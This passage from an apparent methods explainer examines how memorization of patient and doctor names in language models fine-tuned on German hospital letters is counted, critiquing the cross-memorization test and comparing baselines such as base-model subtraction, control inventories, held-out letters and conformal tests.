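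An invented example with four prompts shows how the totals and unique counts behave:

| Name in the letter | Name in the output | Direct test | Cross-memorization test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber | Weber | hit | hit |
| Albrecht | Weber | miss | hit |
| Huber | Weber | miss | hit |
| Schmid | Tessmer | miss | miss |

The direct test gives 1 (1) and the cross-memorization test gives 3 (1). Subtracting the totals correctly gives two cross-record hits. Subtracting the unique counts wrongly gives zero, because the one name in the cross-record hits is also among the direct hits. The program therefore has to collect the unique names from the cross-record hits separately.

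Szep and colleagues report only the combined count. For their fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, it is 1,604 hits with 1,334 different names, including 1 direct hit. That leaves 1,603 cross-record hits, with either 1,333 or 1,334 different names. The difference is trivial here, but it wouldn't be for a model with many direct hits. They also don't say whether an output with two inventory names counts once or twice. This could matter because a 25-token output has room for a signature block with several doctors' names.

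### Building the inventory

The inventory should contain the personal data in the training records and nothing else. Szep and colleagues compared outputs with all personal data of the same kind "in the dataset", but they trained on only 80% of the letters and kept the rest for validation and testing. If their inventory covered the whole dataset, some hits may be names that appear only in letters not used for training.

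Entries also need a common form. A program that treats the labels "Herr Weber", "Dr. Weber" and "Weber" as three entries will overstate the number of different names. Removing the titles solves this, but the tester still has to choose between surnames and full names. The output "Weber" would match the surname inventory of any large German hospital. A full name such as "Klaus-Peter Weber" is much less likely to match by chance, but many letters give only the surname after "Herr" or "Frau", as the sample letter from Munich does for its patient.

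Other researchers also count hits from any record, mostly for data that is harder to guess. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) counts an extraction whenever an email address appears both in the training data and in one of 25,000 outputs. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), researchers searched 15,000 outputs for strings that looked like personal data, such as phone numbers and addresses, and looked them up in a very large reference collection of text. Of the outputs with such a string, 85.8% contained a real match. The lookup excludes made-up strings. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out that a model can produce a valid-looking email address that was never in its training data.

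An email address that matches the inventory is fairly good evidence of memorization in itself. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on Enron emails recovered 1.95% of the addresses in its training text from their prefixes, but only 0.12% of those in comparable text it had not trained on. A match on a surname like Weber is much weaker evidence.

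### How many hits to expect without memory

The following numbers are invented. A tester runs 20,000 prompts on a model that has never seen the records. In 30% of the outputs the model writes a name, which makes 6,000 guessed names. Of these, 25% happen to be in the inventory. The cross-memorization test therefore gives

$$20{,}000\times 0.30\times 0.25=1{,}500$$

hits, all without memory. In the direct test a guess counts only if it is the right name for that particular record. Suppose this happens once in 2,000 guesses. The direct test then gives 6,000 / 2,000 = 3 hits.

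The gap of 1,500 to 3 follows from what each test adds up. Let *q* be the share of outputs that contain a name, *g*(*v*) the share of guessed names that are *v*, and *f*(*v*) the share of prompts for which *v* is the right answer. If the guesses have nothing to do with the individual record, the expected counts are

$$E[X]=n\,q\sum_{v\in V} g(v)\qquad\qquad E[D]=n\,q\sum_{v\in V} g(v)\,f(v)$$

Suppose that 3% of the guessed names are Weber and that Weber is the right answer for 1% of the prompts. Weber alone then contributes 180 hits to the cross-memorization test and about 2 to the direct test. Only the direct count includes the factor *f*(*v*), which is small even for common names and keeps that count low.

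Three things can raise the count of 1,500 even if the model has memorized nothing. The first is a longer inventory. If the tester adds the names from another ten years of letters, the share of guesses that match an entry might rise from 25% to 35%, and the count from 1,500 to 2,100. The first few hundred entries matter most because they include the common surnames that a model is likely to output. Later entries are mostly rare names and add less. The direct count barely changes, since each output still has only one right answer.

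Fuzzy matching raises the count further. Schmid and Schmidt are different surnames, both common in Munich, but they score 92 in the plain comparison of SeatGeek's *thefuzz*, above the 90% threshold that Szep and colleagues used. Hofmann and Hoffmann score 93. In the direct test, "Schmidt" counts as a near match only if the patient in that letter is named Schmid, whereas in the cross-memorization test it counts after any prompt if there is a Schmid anywhere in the files. If such near matches raise the share from 35% to 40%, the count reaches 2,400.

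The model may also write names more often, because fine-tuning on hospital letters teaches it where names go in such letters. If 60% of the outputs contained a name instead of 30%, the original 1,500 would double to 3,000, even if each name were as much of a guess as before. The model may also write fewer names, as when the model of Szep and colleagues learned to write placeholders instead. A tester should therefore report how many outputs contained any name at all. Dividing the hits by this number gives roughly what Lukas and colleagues call *precision*, the share of generated personal data that occurs in the training set. Precision varies with the amount of text generated. In their attack on the court cases, it fell from 50% after 500,000 tokens to 30% after four million, as the model used up the names it was most likely to produce. Szep and colleagues don't report how many outputs contained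 names, so their counts don't show whether a model guessed better or only more often.

If the guesses were independent, the 1,500 would rarely be off by more than about 75. They are not independent, because a model produces some names much more often than others. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked chat models for short biographies of fictional experts, 30 times per prompt set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in up to 93% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in 66%, while the later Sonnet 4.6 used it in only 6%. Hospital letters constrain a model much more than a request for an invented expert, so these percentages don't apply to them. But a name that makes up a tenth of the 6,000 guesses adds 600 hits if it is in the inventory and none if it isn't. A small change in the model, such as a new random seed, can replace one frequent name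 with another and change the count by hundreds.

### Names in the discharge letters

For the discharge letters, Szep and colleagues ran the cross-memorization test on names with the same seven models and the same two kinds of prefix as in the direct test:

| Model | True prefix, before | True prefix, after | Enhanced prefix, before | Enhanced prefix, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,940 (719) | 1,604 (1,334) | 9,638 (3,974) | 11,754 (4,453) |
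| Llama 3.2 3B | 945 (558) | 4,803 (1,236) | 9,112 (3,221) | 13,920 (3,560) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,781 (1,002) | 5,469 (310) | 8,379 (4,083) | 7,564 (1,281) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,406 (1,090) | 1,539 (1,174) | 4,885 (3,349) | 7,143 (3,105) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,234 (883) | 499 (301) | 2,338 (1,352) | 5,925 (1,080) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,183 (671) | 1,437 (770) | 8,934 (2,774) | 6,292 (3,098) |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3,272 (1,528) | 9,185 (4,626) | 10,633 (6,466) | 11,650 (5,505) |

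The letters never left the hospital's systems, so the base models cannot have memorized them. The base models' hits, between 945 and 3,272 with the true prefix, most likely reflect common German names. A few may be names of senior doctors, who publish papers and appear on public websites. The Llama 3.2 1B base model has 9,638 hits here, compared with 25 in the direct test with the enhanced prefix, which had seemed high for a baseline.

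Adding the first letter raises the number of hits for every base model, by a factor of about two to ten. The next word now has to start with, say, an A, and after "Mr A" it is nearly always a surname rather than a placeholder or an ordinary phrase. A larger share of outputs therefore contains a name, which produces more hits. Because the A is in the prompt, the output for Albrecht begins with "lbrecht", and the program must put the letter back before it looks for a match. Otherwise, fuzzy matching would still accept "lbrecht" for Albrecht at 93% but reject "eber" for Weber at 89%.

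How much of the difference between the "before" and "after" columns is noise? Llama 3.2 1B is the only model for which Szep and colleagues repeated ordinary fine-tuning with different seeds:

| | True prefix | Enhanced prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1,940 (719) | 9,638 (3,974) |
| Run 1 | 1,604 (1,334) | 11,754 (4,453) |
| Run 2 | 376 (343) | 10,078 (3,384) |
| Run 3 | 643 (534) | 6,995 (2,088) |
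| Run 4 | 2,925 (2,014) | 7,043 (3,361) |
| Run 5 | 2,262 (1,181) | 13,307 (4,915) |
| Mean of the five runs | 1,562 (1,081) | 9,835 (3,640) |
| Standard deviation | 1,073 (669) | 2,813 (1,100) |

Among five identically trained models, the highest hit count with the true prefix is almost eight times the lowest. The mean of 1,562 ± 1,073 is below the base model's 1,940, but by much less than one standard deviation. With the enhanced prefix, the mean of 9,835 ± 2,813 is almost the same as the base model's 9,638. Two of the five runs exceed the base model with the true prefix, and three do with the enhanced prefix. For this model, then, the cross-memorization test provides no evidence that fine-tuning made it produce more of the hospital's names, although Szep and colleagues rank it second among the Llama models for its increase in leakage after fine-tuning.

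Its unique counts are a little more suggestive. With the true prefix, the base model produced 719 distinct names and the first fine-tuned model produced 1,334, so at least 615 of the fine-tuned model's names are new. But a model that only makes different guesses will also produce new names, and two of the five runs produced fewer distinct names than the base model.

Three models produce more hits after fine-tuning than guessing at the base model's level would explain, and only with the true prefix. Llama 3.2 3B has about five times as many hits as before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B about three times as many, and Qwen 3 1.7B nearly three times. The highest of the five runs with Llama 3.2 1B was only 1.5 times its base count. If the other models vary to a similar degree, chance differences between training runs are unlikely to account for increases this large. That similarity is an assumption,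 because there is only one run of each of the other models.

Total hits rose in all three models, but the number of different names rose in only two. In Qwen 3 1.7B, the number of different names tripled along with the total, from 1,528 to 4,626, so at least 3,098 of them are names that the base model did not produce. Llama 3.2 3B went from 558 different names to 1,236, and each appeared about four times on average, up from less than twice. In Llama 3.1 8B, the total tripled while the number of different names fell from 1,002 to 310, an average of nearly 18 hits per name. The base model could have already produced all 310. Judged by totals alone, this model's leak is close in size to that of Llama 3.2 3B, but it revealed only a quarter as many different names.

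Most of this disappears with the enhanced prefix. Llama 3.1 8B has fewer hits after fine-tuning than before, and Qwen 3 1.7B has only about 10% more. Hits for Llama 3.2 3B still rise by about half, from 9,112 to 13,920. Gemma 3 4B has 60% fewer hits than its base model with the true prefix but two and a half times as many with the enhanced one. This may be because the fine-tuned model often writes a placeholder after the true prefix and can't after the enhanced one, but Szep and colleagues publish placeholder counts only for Llama 3.2 1B. Hits for Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 12B rise by 9% and 21% with the true prefix, far too little to distinguish from noise.

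A rise above the base model also does not by itself prove memorization, since fine-tuning may have taught the model to write more names, or to favour names common in Bavaria. The tester needs a control to separate these effects from memorization.

### Where the count goes wrong

Some hits are names that the model has copied from the prompt. If the 50 tokens before a patient's name include "Dr. Müller", the model may write "Müller" again, and since Dr. Müller is in the inventory, this counts as a cross-record hit. Any competent language model can do this without having been trained on the letter. Signature blocks make it more likely because they list several doctors in a row. Szep and colleagues don't say whether they excluded such cases. A program can easily find them by searching each prompt for the matched name, and they are best listed separately. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found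 in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that direct hits on email addresses and phone numbers also came almost exclusively from prompts that already contained much of the answer.

Common surnames account for many more hits, even where the text doesn't refer to a person. The surnames Klein, Lange and Kurz are also German words for "small", "long" and "short". If the program ignores capital letters, any output that mentions a small wound or a long history of pain will match a patient called Klein or Lange. In orthopaedic letters, a model that has learned to write about Kirschner wires, which surgeons use to fix broken bones and which are named after Martin Kirschner, will match any patient called Kirschner. Fine-tuning would raise the count in this case, but only because the model has learned some orthopaedics. Street names such as Albrechtstraße cause the same problem.

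Accidental matches can be common even in ordinary clinical text. For *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), researchers inserted randomly drawn names into English hospital notes. In the records of 27,906 patients, they found 18,345 false positive mentions of last names and 29,739 of first names. Checking every output against thousands of names creates many more chances for such coincidences.

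How often they occur depends on how the program searches. A plain fuzzy comparison between a 12-character name and an 80-character output can't score above 26%, even if the output contains the exact name, because the rest of the text counts as a difference. Szep and colleagues must therefore have split the outputs into smaller pieces or used a function that looks for the best-matching part. The *thefuzz* library has such a function, which gives a score of 100 if the shorter string occurs anywhere in the longer one, so "Lang" matches "Langer". It is safer to identify the names in each output first, with the same labelling method as for the records, and compare only those names with the inventory.

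The model may really have memorized some staff names, such as that of the department head who signs most of the letters. But his name is usually on the hospital's website, and its appearance in an output reveals nothing about any patient. Szep and colleagues used search patterns to remove common headers from the letters, yet their printed sample letter still opens with the name of the clinic's director. They also found that the model memorized personal data in headers only at a learning rate ten times as high, so letterheads may contribute less than one would expect. Signatures at the end of the letters are another source of staff names. A hospital testing its own model can use a staff list to keep separate inventories for patients and employees.

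The last problem is that a model can repeat one name many times, as Llama 3.1 8B did. If that model had learned to put a surgeon's name where it belongs, the direct test would have detected this too. The direct test found only 8 hits, so nearly all of the 5,469 cross-memorization hits were names in places where the letter had a different one.

These errors also affect conclusions that seem to have little to do with counting. Szep and colleagues compared how often each name occurs in the training letters with how often a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B produced it, using the enhanced prefix and the cross-memorization test. The best-fitting line was

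$$y=0.047x+1.124$$

so the model would produce a name that occurs 200 times in the letters only about ten or eleven times. Frequency explained less than 24% of the variation, and they concluded that it is a poor predictor of memorization. Lukas and colleagues had found a much closer relationship in all three of their datasets, where a name that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often.

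The plot doesn't settle the disagreement. It comes from run 3 in the table above, in which the model had 6,995 hits. The base model had 9,638 by guessing alone, so all the points in the plot could be guesses too. The axes are also logarithmic and start at one, so the plot leaves out names that the model never produced, which are the ones needed to show whether rare names are safer. Lukas and colleagues reduced the first problem by discarding all personal data that appeared in 13 million tokens of output from the public model. But as they note, this excludes an ordinary citizen called Jim Carrey because the public model produces the actor's name. With hospital letters, the same filter would remove every patient called Weber, including any that the model did memorize.

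### Two different counts for the pathology reports

Szep and colleagues publish two contradictory sets of figures for names in the pathology reports, both from the cross-memorization test with Llama 3.2 1B. In the main comparison of training methods, the count rises after fine-tuning, from 6 (4) to 11 (7) with the true prefix and from 7 (6) to 10 (8) with the enhanced prefix. In an appendix that breaks the results down by type of data, the count falls from 196 to 81.

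The two sets of figures must differ in the prompts, the inventory, the matching rule or the way of counting, but Szep and colleagues don't explain which. A different training run can't be the reason, because the base model has not been fine-tuned and greedy decoding gives the same output every time, so its count should be identical in both places. Sampling doesn't explain the difference either, because the base model's sampled outputs contained 56 different names as direct hits alone, whereas the appendix lists only 17 different items across all types of data.

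The choice of figures affects the interpretation. The researchers conclude from the appendix figures that fine-tuning on a small dataset reduces leakage, because the model stops inventing plausible names and doesn't see new ones often enough to memorize them. The main results instead show a rise from 6 to 11 hits, though that is too small to mean much. The reports contain 6,318 labelled names, so the base model's hits amount to either 0.1% or 3.1% of them, compared with 1.7% of the 113,755 labelled names in the discharge letters.

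The unique counts are more consistent. At least three of the 17 different items in the appendix must be serial numbers, locations or contact details, so the base model's 196 hits come from at most 14 different names. After fine-tuning, the number of different items rises slightly, from 17 to 21, while the total for all types falls by half. By either set of figures, few different names were extracted from more than 2,500 reports.

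## Measuring how often the model would be right by guessing

A hit count is evidence of memorization only if it exceeds what the model would have scored without training on the records. Testers can estimate that score from the base model, from a list of comparable people who were never in the training set, or from matching records kept out of training. The base model is the easiest to use but the weakest control. Held-out records are the strongest, but someone has to set them aside before training starts.

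### Subtracting the base model's score

This control requires the exact base model that was fine-tuned. The tester runs the same prompts through both models, with the same decoding and matching rules, and subtracts the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's.

*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) uses medical and legal conversations about invented people. It takes real questions from Reddit and extends each into a longer exchange in which the user asks for something such as an email to a doctor. Each person has a made-up name, city, email address and date of birth, so these people cannot appear in the base model's pre-training data. The personal data also appears in the assistant's replies, which the training loss covers, so memorization is more likely than in a hospital model whose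 loss excludes the letters.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and tried to recover each person's data from prompts that gave away more or less about the person. Their measure, *Recall@50*, is the share of attempts in which the right answer is among the 50 highest-ranked candidates. For the medical conversations it came out as follows:

| Prompt | Data | Base model | Fine-tuned | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
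| Redacted record | City | 8.03% | 22.63% | 14.60 |
| Redacted record | Email address | 8.97% | 20.78% | 11.81 |
| Redacted record | Date of birth | 0% | 2.56% | 2.56 |
| Name only | City | 11.08% | 15.74% | 4.66 |
| Name only | Email address | 7.88% | 15.85% | 7.97 |
| Name only | Date of birth | 0% | 0.19% | 0.19 |

(The paper's prose gives the first gain as 15.59 points, but the two rates in its table differ by 14.60.)

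With only the name in the prompt, the base model scored 70% as high as the fine-tuned model on cities. Subtracting the base model's score can also change which fine-tuned model appears to leak more. When the prompt contained a short summary of the person's problem, the legal model recovered more cities than the medical model (35.94% versus 20.00%), but gained less over the base model (4.39 points versus 7.93). The people in the legal conversations live in fewer cities, which makes their cities easier to guess.

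With five guesses instead of 50, the gains for email addresses are smaller but still consistent, at 2.10 to 6.69 points in the medical data and 1.82 to 5.79 in the legal data. The method also works on models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the medical conversations, and its Recall@50 for email addresses, given only the name, rose from 5.45% to 13.18%.

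The city results exclude everyone from New York City and Los Angeles because the base model listed those two cities for nearly every prompt. People from these cities would count as hits both before and after fine-tuning, so they would cancel in the subtraction but inflate both raw rates and dilute the average gain. Excluding them makes the figures easier to read, but leaves out the two largest cities in the United States.

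Subtracting the base model's score overstates the gain from fine-tuning when the base model scores badly for some reason other than not having been trained on the records. This happened when Furukawa and Oprea repeated the experiment with an instruction-tuned version of Qwen as the base model. Given only a name, the base model sometimes failed to produce enough valid cities to fill its list. This lowered its score and made the gain from fine-tuning look large, even though the fine-tuned model recovered fewer cities from the name alone than from any other prompt.

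The opposite problem is that fine-tuning teaches a model many things besides the contents of individual records. With a prompt that included the person's age, Recall@50 for dates of birth rose from zero to 1.46%. The model could have achieved this without memorizing any records, because a person aged 21 can have been born in one of two calendar years, and 50 different dates spread over those two years would include the right one about 7% of the time. Fine-tuning may have taught the model only the date format used in these conversations and which birth years go with which ages. The program that generated the fictitious email addresses also followed rules, and a model that has learned those rules can guess new addresses better than the base model can.

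Subtraction can also hide memorization. Suppose a base model gets 1,000 hits by guessing, and fine-tuning teaches it to write placeholders where it used to guess. If it loses 600 of those hits and gains 400 memorized names, the difference is −200. Comparing the two models' outputs prompt by prompt would reveal the 400 new hits, but not whether they came from memory.

### Subtracting a guess made without the person

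An attacker usually has no access to the base model. For that situation Furukawa and Oprea use the fine-tuned model as its own reference. They compare the probability of a candidate *C* after a prompt about the target person, *P*ₜ, with its probability after a generic prompt, *P*₉, such as "The date of birth is":

$$s(C)=\log p(C\mid P_t)-\log p(C\mid P_g)$$

Suppose that after a prompt about a particular woman, the model gives Chicago a probability of 8% and Gainesville 1%. After the generic prompt, it gives Chicago 10% and Gainesville 0.02%. Chicago scores log(0.08/0.10) = −0.22 and Gainesville scores log(0.01/0.0002) = 3.9, so Gainesville now ranks above Chicago. Chicago was likely for anybody, whereas something in the prompt about this woman made Gainesville 50 times as likely.

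Even after the correction, a highly ranked city need not be a memory of the person's record, because a surname can make some cities more plausible than others and the generic prompt contains no surname. Furukawa and Oprea did not use the correction for email addresses, because an address depends so heavily on the name that "The email is" provides no useful baseline. For the other types, they re-ranked only the top 10 cities and the top 20 dates. This can change which candidates are in the first five but not which are in the first 50, so the comparison with the base model is the only correction for common answers in the Recall@50 figures above.

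In a hospital test, the generic prompt might be "The patient is Mr", after which Weber would be fairly likely and Albrecht less so. The subtraction works well for ranking the candidates for one letter, but the tester can't use it to estimate how many hits to expect from guessing across all the letters.

### A second inventory of people who were never in training

The cross-memorization test can include a control without running the model again. The tester compiles a second list, of people who resemble those in the training records but do not appear in them, and compares the fine-tuned model's saved outputs with both lists.

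Suppose the invented model from before, which got 1,500 hits by guessing, writes twice as many names after fine-tuning and gets 3,300 hits. Base-model subtraction attributes 1,800 of these to the letters, although guessing alone would produce 3,000 hits at the doubled rate. A well-matched control inventory would also get about 3,000 hits on the same outputs, which leaves an excess of only 300. The control inventory also removes the effect of a general preference for Bavarian surnames, since both lists contain many of them.

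The control inventory must be as long as the training inventory and have the same mix of common and rare names. A list drawn from all of Germany would contain too few Bavarian surnames and make the excess look too large. Other patients of the same hospital are the best source. The two lists must also treat staff in the same way. If the training inventory includes the surgeons who sign the letters and the control inventory contains only patients, every correctly formed signature adds to the excess.

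Common surnames will be on both lists. An output of "Weber" then counts once for each list and cancels out, so this control can't detect that a model has memorized a patient called Weber. A single name can also skew the result. If a patient called Kirschner is on the training list only, each mention of Kirschner wires increases the excess.

### Matched records kept out of training

The strongest control is a set of letters that the hospital picks at random and holds out before training. The tester labels them and cuts prefixes from them as with the training letters, then runs the prefixes through the fine-tuned model. The direct hit rate on the held-out letters shows how often the model can guess the right name when it has been trained on this hospital's writing but not on the letter itself. Anything the model learns about letters in general during fine-tuning, such as layout and local surnames,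 affects both groups equally.

Szep and colleagues could have used the discharge letters they kept out of training as a control for guessing, but their published counts compare fine-tuned models with base models.

The control fails if the held-out letters aren't really new to the model. A patient who came back two years later may have one letter in each group, so the hospital should divide its records by patient rather than by letter. Doctors are harder to separate because the same ones write letters in both groups. A model that correctly ends a held-out letter with "Dr. Huber" may well have memorized his name from the training letters, which is another reason to count staff separately.

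A hospital that held no letters out of the training data can use letters written after that data was collected as controls. These will match the training letters less closely, because some doctors will have left and some templates will have changed. If names in the control letters are harder to guess than those in the training letters, the baseline will be too low and correct guesses will be mistaken for memorization. The baseline will be too high, hiding memorization, if the model has in effect already seen the control letters.

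### The conformal test

Held-out records give a baseline for a whole set of letters. To judge a single name, the tester also has to decide how high the model's probability for it must be before guessing stops being a reasonable explanation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, take that threshold from the controls by means of a *conformal test*, a statistical method that ranks a new case among known ones. It has five steps:

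1. **Controls.** Choose *N* records that were not in training, by the same rule as the *candidates*, the records under test. They should have the same source, format and length.
2. **Score.** Fix the model, the prompts and the decoding rule in advance. For each control and candidate, compute the probability that the model produces the text in question after its prefix.
3. **p-value.** For a candidate *s*, count the controls *W*ᵢ that score at least as high, add one, and divide by *N* + 1:

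$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\text{score}(W_i)\ge \text{score}(s)\}}{N+1}$$

4. **Threshold.** Choose a tolerable false-positive rate *α*, and let *K* be *α*(*N* + 1) rounded down. The threshold is the *K*th-highest control score, and a candidate counts as memorized only if it scores strictly higher.
5. **Guarantee.** A candidate that was not in training, and that is otherwise like the controls, passes with a probability of at most *K*/(*N* + 1), which is never more than *α*.

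With 999 controls and a false-positive rate of 1%, *K* is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the threshold is the tenth-highest control score. If four controls score at least as high as a candidate, its p-value is (1 + 4)/1,000 = 0.005 and it passes. The candidate still passes with nine such controls, when its p-value is 0.010, but fails with ten, when it is 0.011.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the candidate is just another unseen letter, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places when sorted with the 999 control scores. Only the top ten places lead to a claim of memorization, so the chance of a false claim is 1%. This holds however the scores are distributed. The test does need enough controls, though. With 50, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so no candidate can pass at the 1% level.

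The 1% is an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. A particular set can produce a threshold that is somewhat too low. If the controls are independent draws and the scores have no ties, then with 999 controls the true rate stays below about 1.6% for 95% of the sets.

The guarantee also applies to only one candidate at a time. A hospital that tests 100,000 names at a rate of 0.1% can expect up to 100 false claims, so a handful of passes would prove nothing. Limiting the chance of even one false claim takes far more controls than most testers have. Cooper and colleagues calculate that their 5,000 controls could keep that chance at 5% for only 250 candidates. The less demanding Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of claims that are false, but Cooper and colleagues did not try it in their experiments.

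A candidate that fails the test may still be memorized, because another prompt might get the model to output the name. The test limits false claims of memorization, but not the number of memorized names it misses.

The score should be the probability the model gives the right name, not just a hit or a miss. Under greedy decoding, every score is 1 or 0. To pass at the 1% level, a candidate must score higher than the tenth-highest of the 999 control letters. If 18 control letters produce the right name, that tenth-highest score is 1, so no candidate can pass. With probabilities, the tester can still distinguish a name that the model gives 99% from one that barely came first.

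Matched controls also fix a flaw in the 2020 definition of extraction, which counts a sentence as "stored" if the model repeats it on request. Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-trained model to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 newer ones. It repeated 70.1% of the old passages and 70.6% of the new ones exactly, so success at this task is no evidence of memorization. Controls also account for names that the model can get from the prompt, provided that the control prompts reveal as much as the training prompts do.

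### What the controls show about short texts

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training set. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, which were in that set, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after training data collection had ended. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and the model had to continue it word for word under greedy decoding:

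| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | Floor from unseen passages | Floor as a share of apparent extractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

Testing only the training passages would suggest that the model had memorized 7.54% of them at ten tokens. About a quarter of those are false positives, because the same procedure also "extracts" 1.84% of unseen passages. The comparison doesn't show which passages they are. At 50 tokens, the floor comes from a single control passage that turned out to contain older text, so even 5% is too high.

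Subtracting the floor gives what Cooper and colleagues call the *calibrated memorization rate*. If *G* is the share of training records above the threshold and *α*ₙ the false-positive rate that the controls support, it is

$$\hat M=\hat G-\alpha_N$$

For this measure they replaced greedy hits with probabilities and set the false-positive rate at 0.1%. The calibrated rate was 1.06% for ten-token continuations and 2.64% for 50-token ones. This reverses the order in the table because the threshold is much higher for short continuations. Ten tokens of unseen text are sometimes so predictable that a training passage needs a probability above 0.95 to count. Unseen passages of 50 tokens are almost never predictable, so a probability of about 1 in 110,000 is enough, though sampling would rarely produce such a passage.

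Contaminated controls affected even these figures, because 12 of the 5,000 "new" passages contained text from before the cutoff. Removing them raised the calibrated rate for 50 tokens from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting.

Names are usually shorter than ten tokens. Albrecht, in the invented hospital example, takes two. Cooper and colleagues repeated the greedy test at every length from one to 50 tokens. At one token, the model got 65% of the training passages right and 58% of the unseen ones. At three tokens, it still got about 22% of the unseen passages right, and its score on the training passages was only some ten points higher. So at the length of a typical surname, guessing could account for most of the apparent extractions.

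The 22% does not apply directly to surnames, because three tokens of Wikipedia are often something like "in the United", which is much easier to predict than a patient's name. In the direct extraction test on the Munich letters, base models guessed very few names correctly, so the floor there must be far lower. The cross-memorization test is closer to the Wikipedia case, because thousands of different names count as correct. Still, the Wikipedia result shows that a short exact match is weak evidence of memorization until someone has measured the floor for that type of data.

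Cooper (2026) makes the same objection in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* to a study that reported that fine-tuning lets users extract large parts of copyrighted books. The study's main measure counted matches as short as five words, and the study included no test on books the model had not seen. Cooper wrote the note because people involved in copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the study as evidence.

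### Applying the test to a cross-memorization count

Cooper and colleagues tested passages of text and did not discuss lists of names, so the following extension of their method to the cross-memorization test is untried.

A single control inventory gives a baseline but no useful p-value, because the smallest possible p-value with one control is 1/2. A p-value of 0.001 for the whole count would require 999 control inventories, and no hospital has that many separate patient lists. Testing the names individually is more practical. The candidates are the names that appear only in the training inventory, the controls are the names that appear only in the second inventory, and the score is the number of outputs that contain the name.

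Suppose the second inventory supplies 999 control names, and the tenth most frequent of them appears in 14 outputs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, any training name that appears in 15 or more outputs passes. If 60 of 1,500 training names pass, the rate is 4%, which is 3 percentage points, or about 45 names, more than guessing would explain. This figure is comparable to a count of unique names, not to the total number of times names appear.

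Ties will be common because most names never appear in any output. The rule counts ties against the candidate, which makes the test more conservative but still valid.

Names that appear only on the training list are more common on the whole than names that appear only on the control list, so a model that has memorized nothing will still produce them more often. For example, suppose that 80% of the patients are in the training set and the rest supply the controls. A surname with one bearer is four times as likely to be on the training list as on the control list. A surname with two bearers is 16 times as likely to be only on the training list as only on the control list. To correct for this, the tester can group the names by how common they are in the region and compare candidates only with controls from the same group.

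Even then, names like Klein and Kirschner may pass without memorization if the controls include no equally awkward names. The list of names that pass will normally be short enough to check by hand.

### Can models complete text they have never seen?

Some researchers doubt that reproducing a text shows memorization. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and found 50-token passages in the training data that the models could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages and trained new models on the rest of the data. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

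They also showed that someone can cause this deliberately. They fine-tuned a model on specially constructed texts, and it completed a passage even though the fine-tuning data contained no stretch of a given length from that passage. A search for exact copies would wrongly suggest that the model had never been trained on the passage.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) make a more general objection in *How much do language models memorize?* With a suitable prompt, a model can be made to output almost any string, and a model that can add will give the right sum for two numbers it has never seen together. They propose measuring how much more information a model has about a text than a reference model does. In practice, this is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for the text to the reference model's, or zero if the reference model's probability is higher. If the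 reference model assigns Albrecht's name a probability of 0.2% and the fine-tuned model assigns it 1.8%, the fine-tuned model has log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, of information about his name that the reference model lacks. If the probability for Weber is 3% under the reference model and 1.5% under the fine-tuned model, the result is zero.

Cooper and colleagues reply that the models had already seen much of the supposedly unseen text. They argue that neither group removed near-duplicates of training text from the passages it treated as new, and that a model completing a near-duplicate is drawing on memory. They add that a claim of memorization always refers to a particular procedure and baseline, so the failure of one procedure does not discredit another that has proper controls.

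Liu and colleagues' results largely support the first part of this reply. When they also deleted passages that only partly overlapped with the targets, the share of targets that the new models still completed fell from about 40% to about 1%. This experiment accounted for at least some near-duplicates, although the reply suggests that Liu and colleagues ignored them. They attribute the remaining completions to leftover overlaps and to predictable patterns such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the search with a smaller OLMo 2 model and found many software licences and other standard texts among the completed passages. Like the closing sentences of hospital letters, such texts exist in many slightly different copies.

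Matched controls also handle the addition example, which involves no near-duplicate. A model that can add will solve unseen sums as often as sums from its training data, so the tester will not claim that it memorized the training sums. Morris and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues thus agree that a correct output must be compared with a baseline, and differ mainly on whether the baseline should come from another model or from other data.

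Neither side's notion of unseen text quite works for surnames, because practically every German surname, including those on any control list, occurs somewhere in a large model's pre-training data. Cooper and colleagues had the same problem with continuations of one or two tokens, because excluding those that had appeared before would have left no controls. A control name can be new only in the sense that it was not in the hospital's letters. The tester can therefore check whether fine-tuning made the model more likely to put Albrecht's name in his own letter, or made it produce the names of the hospital's patients more often than those of comparable strangers, but not whether the model had ever been trained on a name.

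## Checking whether the prompt supplied the answer

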